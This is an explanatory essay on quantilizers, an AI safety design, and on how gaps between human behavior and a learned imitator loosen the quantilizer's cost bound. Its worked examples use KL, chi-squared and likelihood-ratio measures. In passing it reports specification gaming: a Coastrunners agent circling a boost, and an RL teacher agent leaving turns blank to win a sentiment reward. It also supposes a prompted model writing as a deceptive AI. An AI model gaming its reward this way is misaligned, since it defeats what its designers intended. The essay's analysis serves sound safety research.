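# The gap between human behavior and a learned imitation of it, and what it does to a quantilizer's cost bound

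## What a quantilizer guarantees and where the learned model enters

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that picks an action at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted range of behavior, whereas a conventional agent takes the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, introduced the idea in 2015 and presented a paper on it at a workshop in 2016. In most discussions the trusted range is human behavior, so the agent takes actions that a person might well have taken but that score better than average. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something engineers could build as it stands.

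Quantilizers are designed to address a common failure in machine learning, in which designers give a system a score that leaves out part of what they want, and the system finds a way to score well that they would never have accepted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) includes the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and raised its score by circling endlessly through one boost, never finishing the race. A person doing the same job would show a good deal of restraint that nobody wrote into the score. A quantilizer is meant to preserve this restraint by drawing its actions from the ones people take.

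Taylor proved an upper bound on the expected harm from such an agent, stated as a multiple of the harm people do. The bound holds when the agent draws from actual human behavior, but any real system would draw from a model that has learned to imitate people, and the model will differ from them somewhere. This difference is a problem even if people are safe enough to imitate, which is a separate question.

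### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a probability for each available action (the base distribution), a score for each action, and a number q that is greater than 0 and at most 1. It sorts the actions from highest to lowest score and keeps those at the top until their probabilities add up to q. It then samples from the actions it kept, in proportion to their original probabilities.

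Let the base distribution be the human distribution H, which gives the probability that the relevant people would take each action. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, uses the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The table gives made-up figures for a similar case, where "cost" means harm that the score does not measure.

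| Action | Probability under H | Score | Cost | Chosen at q = 0.2 | Chosen at q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the portfolio alone | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the money into index funds | 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research and buy one undervalued company | 0.15 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Borrow heavily to bet on one company | 0.04 | 8 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Start a panic and buy at the bottom | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

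The three best-scoring actions have a total human probability of exactly 0.20, so at q = 0.2 the agent picks each one with its human probability divided by 0.2. At q = 0.02, the agent draws from only the best-scoring 0.02 of human probability. That consists of the panic's full 0.01 and 0.01 of the heavy borrowing's 0.04, so the agent picks each of them half the time.

People in this example earn an expected score of 2.72 at an expected cost of 1.35. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 earns 6.6 at a cost of 6.75, and the one with q = 0.02 earns 9 at a cost of 52.5. An agent that maximized the score would start a panic every time, for a score of 10 and a cost of 100. A quantilizer with q = 1 reproduces H exactly.

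### The cost bound and its proof

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) for the cost of that action. If a lies wholly inside the kept part, Q(a) equals H(a)/q. If it lies wholly outside, Q(a) is zero. An action on the boundary contributes only some of its probability, as heavy borrowing did at q = 0.02, so its Q(a) is at most H(a)/q. In every case, then,

Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q.

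Because no cost is negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, and summing over all actions gives

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (H(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under H.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of human behavior has at most 10 times the human expected cost, as MIRI puts it, and one that keeps the top 1% has at most 100 times. In the stock-market table, the bound at q = 0.2 is 5 × 1.35 = 6.75, which the agent reaches because it keeps every costly action. At q = 0.02, the bound is 67.5 and the agent's expected cost is 52.5.

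The bound holds whatever the costs are and whichever actions incur them. It holds even if the designer cannot list the ways a plan might go wrong, or if the score is badly mistaken. The score affects which actions the agent favors, but it cannot make any action more than 1/q times as probable as it was among people.

Taylor also showed that no other rule gets a higher expected score with the same cost bound. If an agent took some action a with probability above H(a)/q, a cost function that put all the harm on that action would push the agent's expected cost above 1/q times the human's. So an agent that satisfies the bound for every possible cost function must keep the probability of each action at or below H(a)/q. It gets the highest expected score under this cap by giving as much probability as allowed to the highest-scoring actions first, which is what a quantilizer does.

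Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, such as steering angles, every single action has probability zero under H. An agent that simply chooses the one action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior therefore has no limit on its hidden losses, however heavily the sum weighs resemblance.

### When the bound is worth having

The proof assumes that cost is never negative, and the bound fails without that assumption. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden harm of 100 and the other half has a hidden benefit of 100, so the average cost is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Its expected cost is 100, but the bound is twice the average cost, which is zero. MIRI lists as a weakness of the design that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

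Carey shows how hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If people's average hidden loss is at most k, and no action has a hidden benefit above b, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, this bound is 10 when b = 0 and 28 when b = 2. If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy the human distribution exactly.

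The human expected cost also has to be small, because the bound is that cost divided by q. Carey defines an adequate demonstration as one whose average hidden loss is below a stated k. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an Alignment Forum post that extends quantilizers to sequential decisions, limits the expected cost under the reference distribution to at most 1. A designer who chooses a smaller q gets stronger optimization but a looser bound. If the human expected cost is 1.35 and the designer tolerates an expected cost of up to 10, the smallest q the bound permits is 0.135.

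Starting a panic, which one person in a hundred does, accounts for 1.00 of the human expected cost of 1.35. That cost, and therefore the upper bound on the agent's expected cost, depends mostly on the probability of the rarest action in the table.

The bound also covers only one selection. The "action" can be a whole plan, as in Carey's multi-step games, where the agent selects among complete policies. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that selects afresh at every step. If it keeps the top eighth at each of two steps, a cost that depends on both choices together can rise 64-fold instead of eightfold.

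### From the human distribution to an imitator

The table listed the human probabilities, H, but nobody has such a list for a real job. Designers have only records of what people did. Carey names this as a source of error in his own experiments, where the quantilizers had access only to samples from the base distribution. The usual remedy is to train an imitator, M, on the records and use its probabilities in place of the human ones. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, another Alignment Forum post, describes this arrangement, in which the agent must stay close to a trained estimate of what a human would do.

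The proof still holds when the learned model M replaces the human distribution H. The quantilizer then satisfies Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q, and its expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under M. But the assumption that people are safe enough to imitate is about the expected cost under H, and the proof doesn't relate H to M. It therefore doesn't let us bound the expected cost of a quantilizer built on M from the safety of people alone.

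Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take, some cost function consistent with their good record makes the strategy's expected loss arbitrarily large. This is because the record puts no limit on the harm of an action that is absent from it. Spurious mass here means the probability that an imitator gives to actions people would never or almost never take. Even a little of it voids the guarantee relative to people unless something else limits the cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also accepts that quantilizers that run on generative models lose the formal guarantee relative to normal human actions.

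An imitator can also make the opposite error and miss things that people do. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku, but not in the way a human does. If this AI trains a distribution to imitate a human filling in the grid, that distribution will usually produce wrong answers. A quantilizer built on it can make a correct grid at most 1/q times as probable, so it may still rarely solve the puzzle, which makes it less useful.

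### Measuring the difference between people and imitator

The simplest way to train an imitator is behavior cloning, or supervised learning on the demonstrator's next action. The model receives a situation from the records and assigns a probability to each possible action. Its loss is −ln M(a), where M(a) is the probability it gave to the action a that the person took. Suppose 100 traders faced the same morning, and 97 held their shares while 3 sold. A model that gives these actions probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 has an average loss of 0.135, the lowest possible on this data. A model that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 has an average loss of 0.171.

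The likelihood ratio M(a)/H(a) compares the imitator's probability of taking an action with the human probability. If the true human rates are 97% and 3%, the second model's ratio for selling is 0.10/0.03, so it sells about 3.3 times as often as people do. A ratio of 1 means the two probabilities are equal, and the ratio can grow without limit as H(a) approaches zero.

The total variation distance between M and H is half the sum of the absolute differences |M(a) − H(a)|, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H assign to the same set of actions. Here it is half of 0.07 + 0.07, or 0.07. The distance can also compare long-run behavior. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) constructs a demonstrator who stays in one state forever and an imitator that departs from the demonstrated action with a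 small probability δ at each visit to that state. For δ = 0.01, the total variation distance between their time-averaged distributions of states and actions is almost 0.04.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. Forward KL, KL(H||M) = Σ H(a) ln(H(a)/M(a)), is an average over what people do. For the traders it is 0.037, which is the difference between the two average losses before they were rounded to 0.171 and 0.135. The average loss equals forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the people, so behavior cloning reduces forward KL when it reduces the loss. Reverse KL, KL(M||H) = Σ M(a) ln(M(a)/H(a)), is an average over what the imitator does.

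The two directions of KL divergence differ little for the traders (reverse KL is 0.053), but they differ much more on rare actions. In the next table, the imitator gets the probability of one action badly wrong and keeps all the others in their human proportions. In one column, it takes that action one time in a hundred, while people take it one time in a billion. In the other column, the two probabilities are swapped.

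| Measure | Imitator adds an action people almost never take | Imitator almost drops an action people do take |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under H | 0.000000001 | 0.01 |
| Probability under M | 0.01 | 0.000000001 |
| Likelihood ratio of the action | 10,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| Reverse KL | 0.151 | 0.010 |

Total variation distance is the same for both errors. Forward KL, which behavior cloning reduces, is fifteen times larger for dropping the one action than for adding the other, although adding an action is the error that threatens the cost bound. If people never took the added action, reverse KL would be infinite and forward KL would still be 0.010.

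## Choosing the human distribution the imitator should match

Every measure of imitation error compares M with H, so a designer has to define H before computing any of them. In the example of the 100 traders, H was the share of the group who sold on one particular morning. It could instead have been the chance that one particular trader would sell, which might well be 0 or 1. An imitator can match one of these closely and be far from the other.

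### The objection that people are nearly predictable

In March 2019, Rohin Shah summarized Taylor's paper in his AI alignment newsletter, and Wei Dai asked in the comments where the base distribution would come from. Dai argued that a very good model of a human would predict one action with near certainty. A worse model would spread some probability over other actions, but the spread would reflect the learning algorithm more than the human.

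If the imitator is as good as Dai imagined, a quantilizer has little to select from. Suppose M gives one action a probability of 0.999. The other actions share 0.001, so at q = 0.1 the quantilizer takes one of them at most 1% of the time and behaves almost exactly like a plain imitator. To get different behavior, the designer has to lower q to about 0.001. If the other actions score better, the agent then chooses only among actions that M gave a tiny probability instead of zero.

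Dai considered whether the person could help by deliberately acting unpredictably, for instance by randomizing, but didn't see how they would do it. The philosophical paper *Why Be Random?* examines a related question, which is when an agent with free access to a coin of any bias would be rational to let it settle a decision, since the agent thereby gives up some authority over what happens. For a quantilizer, randomizing would remove the need to train an imitator. If a person writes down three acceptable plans and rolls a die to choose one, H is exactly one third for each. But with only three plans to select from, the quantilizer already takes the best-scoring plan every time at q = 1/3, and a smaller q changes nothing.

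Another commenter suggested avoiding human models by basing each action's probability on a penalty for side effects. The safety of human behavior would then no longer support the cost bound, so the bound would need a separate argument that actions with a low penalty do little harm.

### Human randomness and model uncertainty

Dai's objection depends on a difference between two reasons a prediction can be spread out. In *How to think of uncertainty and calibration … (2)*, the machine learning researcher Cho points out that a predictive distribution amounts to a claim that several answers are likely, then asks where that uncertainty comes from. He also notes that a model can turn arbitrary scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. So an imitator's outputs can add up to 1 without being the frequencies of anything people do.

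Suppose an imitator assigns a 3% probability to a trader selling her shares one morning. Her behavior may really vary, so that she would sell on about three of 100 identical mornings. Or she may follow a fixed rule that the imitator has not learned, and would keep her shares on all 100. Enough of the right data would lower the 3% to zero if she follows the rule, but would leave it at 3% if her behavior varies.

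A quantilizer behaves the same way whether the trader is changeable or follows the rule, because its only input is the number. If selling scores best and q = 0.03, it sells every time. A changeable trader sometimes sells too, so the agent is selling more often than she does, and her expected cost already includes the harm from selling. But if she follows the rule, H(sell) is zero and she would never sell, so her good record is no evidence about the harm.

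Good calibration does not prevent this problem. An imitator is calibrated if the person takes an action half the time when the imitator gives it a 50% probability, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a driver crosses a junction only when the light is green, which is half the time, and the imitator has no information about the light. It learns to cross with a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated and matches the driver's long-run frequency. The imitator therefore runs a red light on a quarter of its approaches, though the driver never does. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a score that rewards speed always crosses, so it runs a red light on half of its approaches. Its cost is twice the imitator's, as the bound allows, but the driver's cost is zero, so no finite multiple of the driver's cost bounds the quantilizer's.

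The driver's choices were safe because they depended on information the imitator didn't have. Such gaps in information matter even in familiar situations, and they grow in situations unlike the training data.

### One person at one moment

The most literal target for an imitator is the distribution H over what this person would do right now. No amount of data can reveal this H directly, because the moment happens only once and yields one action. If the trader keeps her shares, H(sell) could be 0, but it could also be 0.3, in which case she had a 70% chance of keeping them. A designer can assume that her probabilities are similar at similar moments and pool her actions from those moments, but the pooled frequency describes her behavior over a range of moments, which is a different target.

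The cost bound means very little here if Dai is right about how predictable people are. With a perfect imitator, the quantilizer would do what the person was going to do anyway, at the same cost and with the same score. If the imitator were imperfect, the quantilizer could improve on the person only through the imitator's mistakes.

### One person under varied conditions

Shah replied that he had no great answer to Dai, but he offered a way to get a wider distribution from a single person. There are many plans he could have taken, he wrote, and he mostly failed to take them because of what he happened to think of, not because he had judged them bad. A very good predictor could therefore start from a distribution over initial states and work out the distribution of actions that follows from it. In symbols,

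H(a) = Σ p(s)H(a|s),

where s is a starting condition, p(s) is the probability the designer gives it, and H(a|s) is the chance that the person takes action a from there. Even if H(a|s) is always 0 or 1, H(a) can spread over many actions. For a choice from a list, Shah suggested changing the order of the options or how they are presented. For actions in a physical environment, the person might feel slightly warmer or colder, or might have just thought of some random words.

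Shah gives the example of deciding whether to wear a jacket, a decision that gets worse if the prediction assumes a different temperature. Suppose it is cold and the person would certainly take a jacket, but in 20% of the imagined conditions it is warm enough that they would leave it at home. Then H(no jacket) is 0.2. If the score rewards traveling light, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 always goes out into the cold without a jacket, even though the person chose sensibly under every condition. As with the driver at the junction, the agent carries out in one situation an action that the person chose for another.

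The cost in the bound is therefore the cost of acting, in the actual situation, on choices the person made in varied versions of it. The person's ordinary safety record measures this cost only if the variations don't change the merits of each action. Reordering a list usually leaves those merits unchanged, but changing the temperature doesn't. Shah thought the approach would be fine in most cases, especially if designers varied different things in different domains.

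Experiments could reveal some of this H. A researcher could give one person the same choice in several orders and wordings, though the person may remember their earlier answers. Nobody can repeat a person's whole working day with the person slightly colder. For the rest, the designer would have to rely on the imitator's predictions about conditions that never occurred. The designer also decides how likely each condition is, which matters when q is small. If the designer gives exhaustion a probability of 1%, and exhausted people choose the plans that happen to score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 acts as though the person were always exhausted.

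### A population of people

For a population, H(a) is the share of people who would take action a in the given situation. This H can be broad even if every member is perfectly predictable, because the members differ. It is also the easiest of the four targets to observe. A researcher can put many people in the same situation with the same information and count what they do.

Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. If the score measures success and the imitator matches these people, a quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of their attempts makes coffee every time. With random motor commands as the base distribution, it would need an extremely small q to do anything useful, because almost all such commands would only make the robot twitch.

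The human cost in the bound is then an average across the population, including its worst members, such as the one person in a thousand who would steal the money in their care. A designer can restrict the population to trained and vetted people, but then the data should come from them too. The people in the population must also not have important information that the imitator lacks, or it will copy their actions without the knowledge that made those actions safe, as it did with the driver.

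Pooling people's behavior can also produce combinations of actions that none of them would produce alone. A chess engine might beat every member of a club while playing only moves that the members would recognize as good. But selecting each move separately weakens the bound, so the designer would need H over complete games, and records of complete games are much scarcer than records of moves.

### A language model prompted to write as a certain kind of person

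*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a language model on human text and prompting it with "You are a good person who wants to accomplish", followed by the task. The model then continues with that person's description of how they intend to do it. According to the post, this should work much of the time, but the model might write as someone who only thinks they are good, since such a person fits the prompt just as well.

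Here H is the distribution of what people would have written after those words. Almost nobody has written them, so there is hardly any text from which to estimate H by counting. A designer could recruit people who meet some definition of "good" and ask each of them for a plan, but H would then be the distribution of that group's plans instead of the text people would write after the prompt. Otherwise, the prompted distribution depends on how the model generalizes from other text. A designer might still compare the model's answers with those of real groups, as researchers have done for opinions and choices. The natural choice of model is a base model, which is trained only to predict text, because further training with rewards would pull its probabilities away from human writing.

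The prompt is itself a form of selection. Carey, posting as RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, treats models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. The reason is the definition of conditional probability. Write P for the distribution of human writing:

P(text | prompt) = P(prompt and text)/P(prompt) ≤ P(text)/P(prompt),

where P(text) on the right is the probability of the text after any opening. This has the same form as Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q, with P(prompt) in place of q. If a prompt has twenty words and each has a probability of one in ten given the words before it, q is 10⁻²⁰. The bound then permits an expected cost 10²⁰ times that of human writing in general, and Carey concludes that any such guarantee is very weak. A weak bound doesn't show that the text is dangerous, since what follows a harmless prompt may be safer than average.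 But the designer would have to establish that in some other way.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also considers a prompt that asks for a "good and extremely capable person", which raises both performance and the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. If a quantilizer then keeps only the best of many samples, it may select text written as if by a biologist more capable than any who exists, or by a deceptive AI pretending to be one. A discussion under the post compares such wording to a score, because introducing a text as Nobel-winning research implicitly labels it as high quality. A designer who asks for capability in the prompt and then sets q = 0.1 has selected twice, and the factor-of-10 bound covers only the second selection.

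### A choice among three plans

Suppose a charity is short of money, and its treasurer can cut spending (score 3), appeal to donors (score 5), or borrow from a fund that donors restricted to another purpose (score 10). Borrowing has a hidden cost of 100, and the other two options have none. The probabilities below are made up, and each row assumes an imitator that matches its target exactly.

| Target | H(cut) | H(appeal) | H(borrow) | Expected cost under H | Chance of borrowing at q = 0.1 | Quantilizer's expected cost |
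|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This treasurer, this morning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This treasurer, varied conditions | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Treasurers of similar charities | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Prompt for a good and extremely capable treasurer | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 15 | 1 | 100 |

In the first three rows, the quantilizer's cost is exactly 10 times the cost under H. In the last row, the bound of 150 is higher than the worst possible cost. The agent appeals to donors whenever it doesn't borrow, so its expected score rises from 5 in the first row to 6, 7.5 and 10 in the next three.

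The 0.02 in the second row might come from versions of the briefing that leave out the restriction on the fund. In that case, the treasurer would borrow only when she had no reason not to, but the quantilizer borrows a fifth of the time from a fund that is restricted. The 0.05 in the third row means one treasurer in twenty would borrow from the fund knowing it was restricted.

Suppose an imitator is meant to match the first row but has little data on this treasurer, and gives the three plans probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. A quantilizer built on it borrows every time, at a cost of 100, although she never would. If those probabilities had been the true shares of a group of treasurers choosing each plan, the expected human cost would have been 10, and the quantilizer's cost of 100 would have been within the bound.

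If an imitator matched the third row perfectly, its likelihood ratio for borrowing would be 1 against treasurers in general, 2.5 against this treasurer under varied conditions, and infinite against this treasurer this morning. Accuracy on data from the whole profession therefore supports a cost bound relative to the profession, but doesn't establish how the agent compares with the person whose job it is doing.

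## How much imitation error the cost bound can absorb

An imitator M trained to match a human distribution H will still be wrong somewhere. When MIRI announced quantilizers, it cautioned that the design depends strongly on how the designer specifies the base distribution. Taylor proved that the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the imitator's. To relate the agent's cost to human behavior, the designer also needs to bound the imitator's expected cost in terms of the human's. The three cost bounds below are derived here rather than taken from published theorems, and each takes only a few lines to check.

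### A limit on every likelihood ratio

Assume that the imitator never makes an action more than R times as probable as people do, so that M(a) ≤ R·H(a) for every action a. Multiplying both sides by the cost c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the expected cost under M is at most R times the expected cost under H. Selection multiplies this by at most 1/q, so

expected cost under Q ≤ (R/q) × expected cost under H.

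Imitation error therefore loosens the bound just as stronger selection does. In the stock-market example, people had an expected cost of 1.35, so a designer willing to tolerate an expected cost of 10 could lower q to 0.135. If the imitator might double the probability of any action, the designer could lower q only to 0.27.

A better analysis cannot avoid this loss, according to an optimality theorem that Carey credits to Taylor. If the quantilizer keeps an action that is exactly R times as probable under M as under human behavior, and only that action is harmful, the agent's expected cost equals the bound.

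The condition limits only how much M overstates an action's probability. An imitator that omits some of what people do can still satisfy it, but must then take other actions more often. If M never takes actions that make up half of human behavior, it must take the rest twice as often on average, so R is at least 2. For any imitator that always acts, R is at least 1.

### Allowing for a few large errors

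If the imitator gives any probability at all to an action people never take, its likelihood ratio for that action is infinite and no R is large enough. The designer can allow for such errors by also accepting a small probability δ that the ratio doesn't cover. The condition becomes

M(A) ≤ R·H(A) + δ for every set of actions A.

This version also needs a maximum cost, C. Let A contain every action whose probability under M is more than R times its probability under H. On these actions, M exceeds R·H by at most δ in total, and each unit of that excess adds at most C to the expected cost. The imitator's expected cost is therefore at most R times the human one plus δC. After selection,

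expected cost under Q ≤ (R × expected cost under H + δC)/q.

This example uses q = 0.01, a human expected cost of 0.000001, C = 1 and R = 2. A quantilizer that drew from the true human distribution would have a cost bound of 0.0001. The table gives the bound for an imitator at various values of δ.

| δ | Part of the bound due to R | Part due to δ | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0002 |
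| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0102 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.1002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 | 1 (the maximum cost) |

At δ = 0.0001 the bound is about 0.01, roughly a hundred times the bound for true humans, and 98% of it comes from δ. This δ has such a large effect because the people in this example rarely cause harm. If every harm costs 1, they cause one harm in a million choices, so an extra 0.0001 probability of harmful actions would make the imitator about a hundred times worse than they are. To keep the bound at or below 0.001, the designer needs a δ of no more than 0.000008. Once δ reaches q, the bound is useless, because the agent might take only the actions that δ covers.

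The smallest δ that works for a given R is the sum of M(a) − R·H(a) over the actions where this difference is positive. Information theorists call this sum the E-gamma divergence, and at R = 1 it equals the total variation distance. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) traces the divergence to channel coding and notes its later use in differential privacy, a method for protecting individuals' records in a data set.

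Many pairs of R and δ satisfy the condition for the same imitator, and the designer can use whichever pair gives the lowest bound. For example, suppose a driver's steering corrections follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and an imitator's corrections follow one with a standard deviation of 1.1 degrees. The likelihood ratio is above 5,000 for a correction of 10 degrees and keeps growing for larger corrections, so no R bounds it for every action. But δ only has to be about 0.001 for R = 2, and about 0.0000003 for R = 10. With the other numbers as before, the cost bound is 0.099 for R = 2 and 0.001 for R = 10.

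A larger R helps here because the driver occasionally makes large corrections, so we can learn something about their cost from her record. If people take an action with probability 0.00001 and their expected cost is 0.000001, the action can't cost more than 0.1. For actions people never take, R·H(a) is zero for any R, so all of their probability under M counts toward δ, and only C limits their cost.

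### Costs with a finite variance

A designer who can't name a maximum cost may still be willing to assume that cost has a finite variance under H. The measure of imitation error that goes with this assumption is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(M||H) = Σ (M(a) − H(a))²/H(a).

It equals the average likelihood ratio over the imitator's own actions, minus 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of cost under H. The difference between the two expected costs is Σ (M(a) − H(a))(c(a) − m), where m is the human expected cost. Subtracting m changes nothing, because M and H both sum to 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, shows that this difference is at most σ√χ²(M||H). Therefore

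expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under H + σ√χ²(M||H))/q.

Suppose each harm has a cost of 1 and people cause harm in one in a million choices, so the standard deviation of the cost, σ, is about 0.001. At q = 0.01, a chi-squared divergence of 0.0001 gives a cost bound of 0.0011, and a divergence of 1 gives a bound of about 0.1. If the imitator never makes a choice more than twice as likely as people do (R = 2), the divergence could still be as high as 1, but the R/q result gives a bound of 0.0002. The chi-squared result is therefore mainly useful when no finite R exists.

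Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a theorem of the same form about agents trained on an imperfect score. They compare the agent with a base policy, a baseline way of behaving, and assume that the score has a positive correlation r with the designer's true objective under that policy. If training raises the agent's score by g standard deviations, its true performance changes by at least

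(g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

standard deviations. Here χ² compares how often the agent and the base policy encounter each combination of situation and action. The theorem applies only if the agent never reaches a combination that the base policy never reaches.

Like Taylor's bound, the theorem compares the agent with the base policy, not with the people it models. In the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and his coauthors used, the base policy was a common model of human driving. Their theorem can show that an agent improves on this model. To claim that the agent improves on real drivers, a designer would also have to know how the model differs from them.

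### Why a low training loss is not enough

Behavior cloning reduces forward KL, and forward KL can be low when an imitator is unsafe to select from. Let M follow H with probability 0.98 and take spurious actions, which people never take, with probability 0.02. Every human action then has 0.98 times its true probability, so

KL(H||M) = −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.020 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Reverse KL is infinite, and so is χ²(M||H).

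If the spurious actions score highest, they fill the top 2% of M's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the top 1%, so it always takes a spurious action. With q = 0.1, it takes one 20% of the time. In general, if spurious actions with total probability s rank highest, they make up s/q of the agent's behavior, or all of it once s reaches q. To hold that share to 1% at q = 0.01, the designer would have to keep s to 0.0001, which adds only 0.0001 nats to forward KL.

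A designer could not easily detect an error of 0.020 nats from the training loss. The average loss is the forward KL plus the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how unpredictable people are. If that entropy is 1.50 nats, the imitator's loss is 1.52. A perfect imitator of people whose entropy is 1.52 nats would have the same loss, and the designer can't tell the two cases apart without knowing the entropy.

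### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to people

If the agent is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to people, then the agent is close to people when closeness is measured by likelihood ratios. If Q(a)/M(a) is at most 1/q and M(a)/H(a) is at most R, then Q(a)/H(a) is at most R/q. The same reasoning fails for KL divergence, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't exceed the total distance through a third.

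*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a common relative of quantilization, in which developers train a language model to earn a reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base model that only predicts text. Proposition 1 proves that for an agent, a trusted demonstrator and an imitator of that demonstrator, KL(agent||imitator) and KL(demonstrator||imitator) can both be at most ε, for any ε above zero, while KL(agent||demonstrator) is infinite.

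The proof needs only one action that the demonstrator never takes and the imitator takes with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1). The agent copies the imitator exactly, so KL(agent||imitator) is zero. KL(demonstrator||imitator) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(agent||demonstrator) is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes the action that the demonstrator never takes.

Even when no probability is exactly zero, a quantilizer's divergence from the demonstrator can be large, though finite. The imitator described earlier takes an action once in a hundred choices when people take it once in a billion, and its forward KL is only 0.010 nats. If that action scores best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always takes it, and its divergence from the imitator is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Its divergence from the demonstrator is ln 1,000,000,000, or 20.7 nats, more than four times the sum of the other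 two divergences.

Imitation training makes KL(demonstrator||imitator) small, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, this is typically all a designer can expect from it. A limit on KL(agent||imitator) keeps the agent from doing things that are very improbable under the imitator. For this limit to also keep the agent from doing what the demonstrator avoids, the imitator must give all of those actions low probability. A small reverse KL, KL(imitator||demonstrator), would indicate that it does, but training doesn't target that divergence.

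An experiment by Cohen and colleagues with a real language model suggests that the gap also occurs in practice. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. They limited its divergence from the base model, Mixtral, to 10 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to leave many of the teacher's turns blank, even when the student had just said something that called for a reply. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a teacher. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of the model. They inferred this from the transcripts and did not count silent teachers in the data.

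Cohen and his coauthors also prove that the argument does work if the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Then KL(agent||imitator) is at least KL(agent||demonstrator), so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. An imitator that always acts can meet this condition only by matching the demonstrator exactly, so their proposal relies on an imitator that sometimes abstains.

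### Weaker conditions when cost has a maximum

A designer might object that a limit on the worst-case ratio is too strict for any learned model to meet. Block and Polyanskiy observe that the ratio between two distributions has no limit in many common settings, and that in high-dimensional problems a limit may exist but be too large to be meaningful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a uniform limit unlikely for language models with long outputs, where small errors in each word multiply.

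When cost has a maximum, the condition with R and δ is enough. One way for the designer to obtain δ is to use the probability that an action drawn from the imitator has a likelihood ratio of R or more, which Sriraman and Block call coverage. Coverage is never smaller than the δ that R requires, but estimating it still requires finding out how often people take those actions.

An overall divergence can also give a limit on δ. Sriraman and Block cite an inequality that does this for a large family of divergences, including both directions of KL. Each divergence D in the family is the average, over H, of some function f of the likelihood ratio, and the inequality gives δ ≤ R·D/f(R). The table shows this limit as a multiple of D.

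| R | Forward KL, KL(H||M) | Reverse KL, KL(M||H) | Chi-squared, χ²(M||H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.0010 |

A low forward KL protects people if it is low compared with q. If forward KL is 0.0001 nats and R = 10, δ is at most about 0.00015. With q = 0.01, C = 1 and a human cost of 0.000001, the cost bound is then about 0.016. A reverse KL of the same size gives about 0.008, and a chi-squared divergence of that size gives about 0.002. The values in the forward KL column never fall below 1 because an imitator can have a low forward KL and still give some probability to actions people never take, and increasing R doesn't remove that probability.

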